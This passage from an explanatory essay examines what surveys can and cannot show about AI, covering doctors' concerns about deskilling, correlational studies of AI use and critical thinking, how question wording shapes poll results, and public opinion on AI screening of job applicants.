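Doctors were far more worried about trainees than about themselves. The survey question was about losing skills, but many trainees have not yet learned them, so part of this concern is that they never will. Doctors early in their careers worried more about themselves (35%) than those with over thirty years in practice (21%). People may forget well-practised skills more slowly, which would explain the difference, but older doctors also have fewer years left in which to lose them.

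The gap between 40% for colleagues and 28% for themselves may be reasonable rather than a sign of vanity, because a doctor with 25 colleagues may expect a few of them to lose skills without expecting to be among them. In its summary, the association emphasised that 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. A journalist could use the same set of questions to report truthfully that 88%, 70% or 28% of doctors were concerned.

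People can worry about deskilling when asked about it alone and still think other problems are more urgent. Wolters Kluwer's *AI survey insights* (2026) reports a separate survey in which health workers and administrators ranked eight risks of AI. Patient safety came first in every group by a wide margin, although deskilling was a particular concern of staff with less than five years' experience.

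### Why these surveys cannot establish deskilling

A worry about losing a skill is a prediction, and it may prevent the loss if it makes a doctor practise without the software. Reports of actual loss would not settle the matter either, because people are poor judges of their own ability. The maths students who had used GPT Base misjudged how much they had learned, and drivers' opinions of their sense of direction poorly predicted how well they navigated virtual mazes. People who have read about deskilling may also blame AI for an ordinary mistake.

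Margondai and colleagues summarise two often-cited 2025 studies of AI use and critical thinking. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking. The link was especially strong among the youngest users, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for at least part of it.

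Lee and colleagues' result covers what people did when AI was available, so it doesn't show what they could do without it. A worker who trusts AI to fix the grammar in an email and doesn't think hard about the result may be using it well. The difficulty of the task could also explain the pattern, since people have more confidence in AI on easy tasks, which need less thought. To show an effect on judgement, researchers would have to find that the same workers later thought less well on their own.

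Gerlich's result is closer to a measure of ability, but a correlation can appear even if AI has no effect. Suppose 100 people take a critical thinking test. Fifty enjoy difficult problems and score 70, and the other fifty do not and score 50. Ten of the first group and thirty of the second use AI heavily, but this changes nobody's score.

| | Enjoy difficult problems (score 70) | Do not (score 50) | Average score |
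|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| Other people | 40 | 20 | 63 |

Heavy AI users could score eight points lower on critical thinking, on average, even if AI had harmed none of them. They might also report more cognitive offloading, because people who dislike hard problems hand more of them to AI. Offloading would then appear to explain how AI lowers critical thinking, when it was another sign of a difference that existed before these people used AI. Adjusting for education or age would reduce this problem, but would eliminate it only if the survey measured every characteristic that mattered.

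The withdrawal trials avoid this problem by assigning access to AI at random. A survey could at least establish the order of events by testing the same people every year, starting before they used AI, and comparing them with similar people who never took it up. This would still be weaker evidence than a trial because people would choose whether to use AI.

### How the question shapes the answer

Small differences between questions can make the public look hostile to AI or relaxed about it. Wolters Kluwer found that 57% of patients were comfortable with AI deciding on insurance coverage completely on its own, and 48% with AI making a diagnosis and recommending treatment. Three months later, in the Pew survey by Yam and colleagues, only 30% of adults were comfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 60% were uncomfortable. They were least willing to accept AI for insurance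 claims.

Opinions are unlikely to have really changed in three months. The patients in the Wolters Kluwer survey came from online panels, and 81% of them used AI at least once a week, whereas Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week. The patients were also judging a list of uses that began with scheduling appointments, and people who have just approved several harmless uses may become more willing to approve the next.

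Survey questions also differ in whether they compare AI with humans. YouGov (2026) found that 32% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 47% told Pew in 2023 that AI would be better than humans at treating job applicants alike. These findings can be consistent, because someone who thinks AI is somewhat biased may think recruiters are worse. A company or court deciding whether to replace a human with AI therefore learns little from a question about trust in AI alone.

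Pollsters also sometimes make people choose between two sweeping statements. Rainie and Anderson report that 64% agreed AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% agreed it would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine ones. Respondents who expected neither had no obvious way to say so. When Pew offered "neither better nor worse" and "not sure" in its questions about human abilities, between 32% and 45% of respondents chose one of those answers, depending on the ability.

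### Opinions about systems people have never seen

In 2023, 61% of Americans had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. Even among people who had applied for a job in the past year, only half had heard anything. Respondents' answers were therefore mostly reactions to a short description, much like those of participants in a vignette experiment.

People who had heard more about AI that reviews applications were less opposed to it. It had the support of 43% of those who had heard a lot about it, 37% of those who had heard a little and 21% of those who had heard nothing. Even those who had heard a lot were about evenly split. This pattern doesn't establish that opposition comes from ignorance and will fade, because the people who had heard more were also more likely to have degrees, and people with high incomes were nearly twice as likely as those with low incomes to support such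 software (38% compared with 20%). People with more education or income may have had less to fear from it.

People who use AI every day also know little more about how it works than adults overall. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for everyone. Both scores are about what guessing would produce if people had to answer every question. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults.

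People may learn even less about algorithmic decisions from using AI every day. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for help, an applicant rejected by a program did not choose to use it and cannot overrule its decision. Treyger and colleagues found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions were more sceptical of them. This is compatible with the optimism of frequent AI users, because the two groups have experienced different things.

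Surveys would be most informative if they asked people whom a program had evaluated, including those it accepted. Pollsters cannot reliably find these people, because applicants can't tell from a standard rejection email whether a person or a program made the decision. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of adults wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate applicants or workers, and fewer than 6% disagreed. If employers disclosed this, pollsters could ask applicants about a decision they had experienced and compare their answers with those of people whom a recruiter had rejected.
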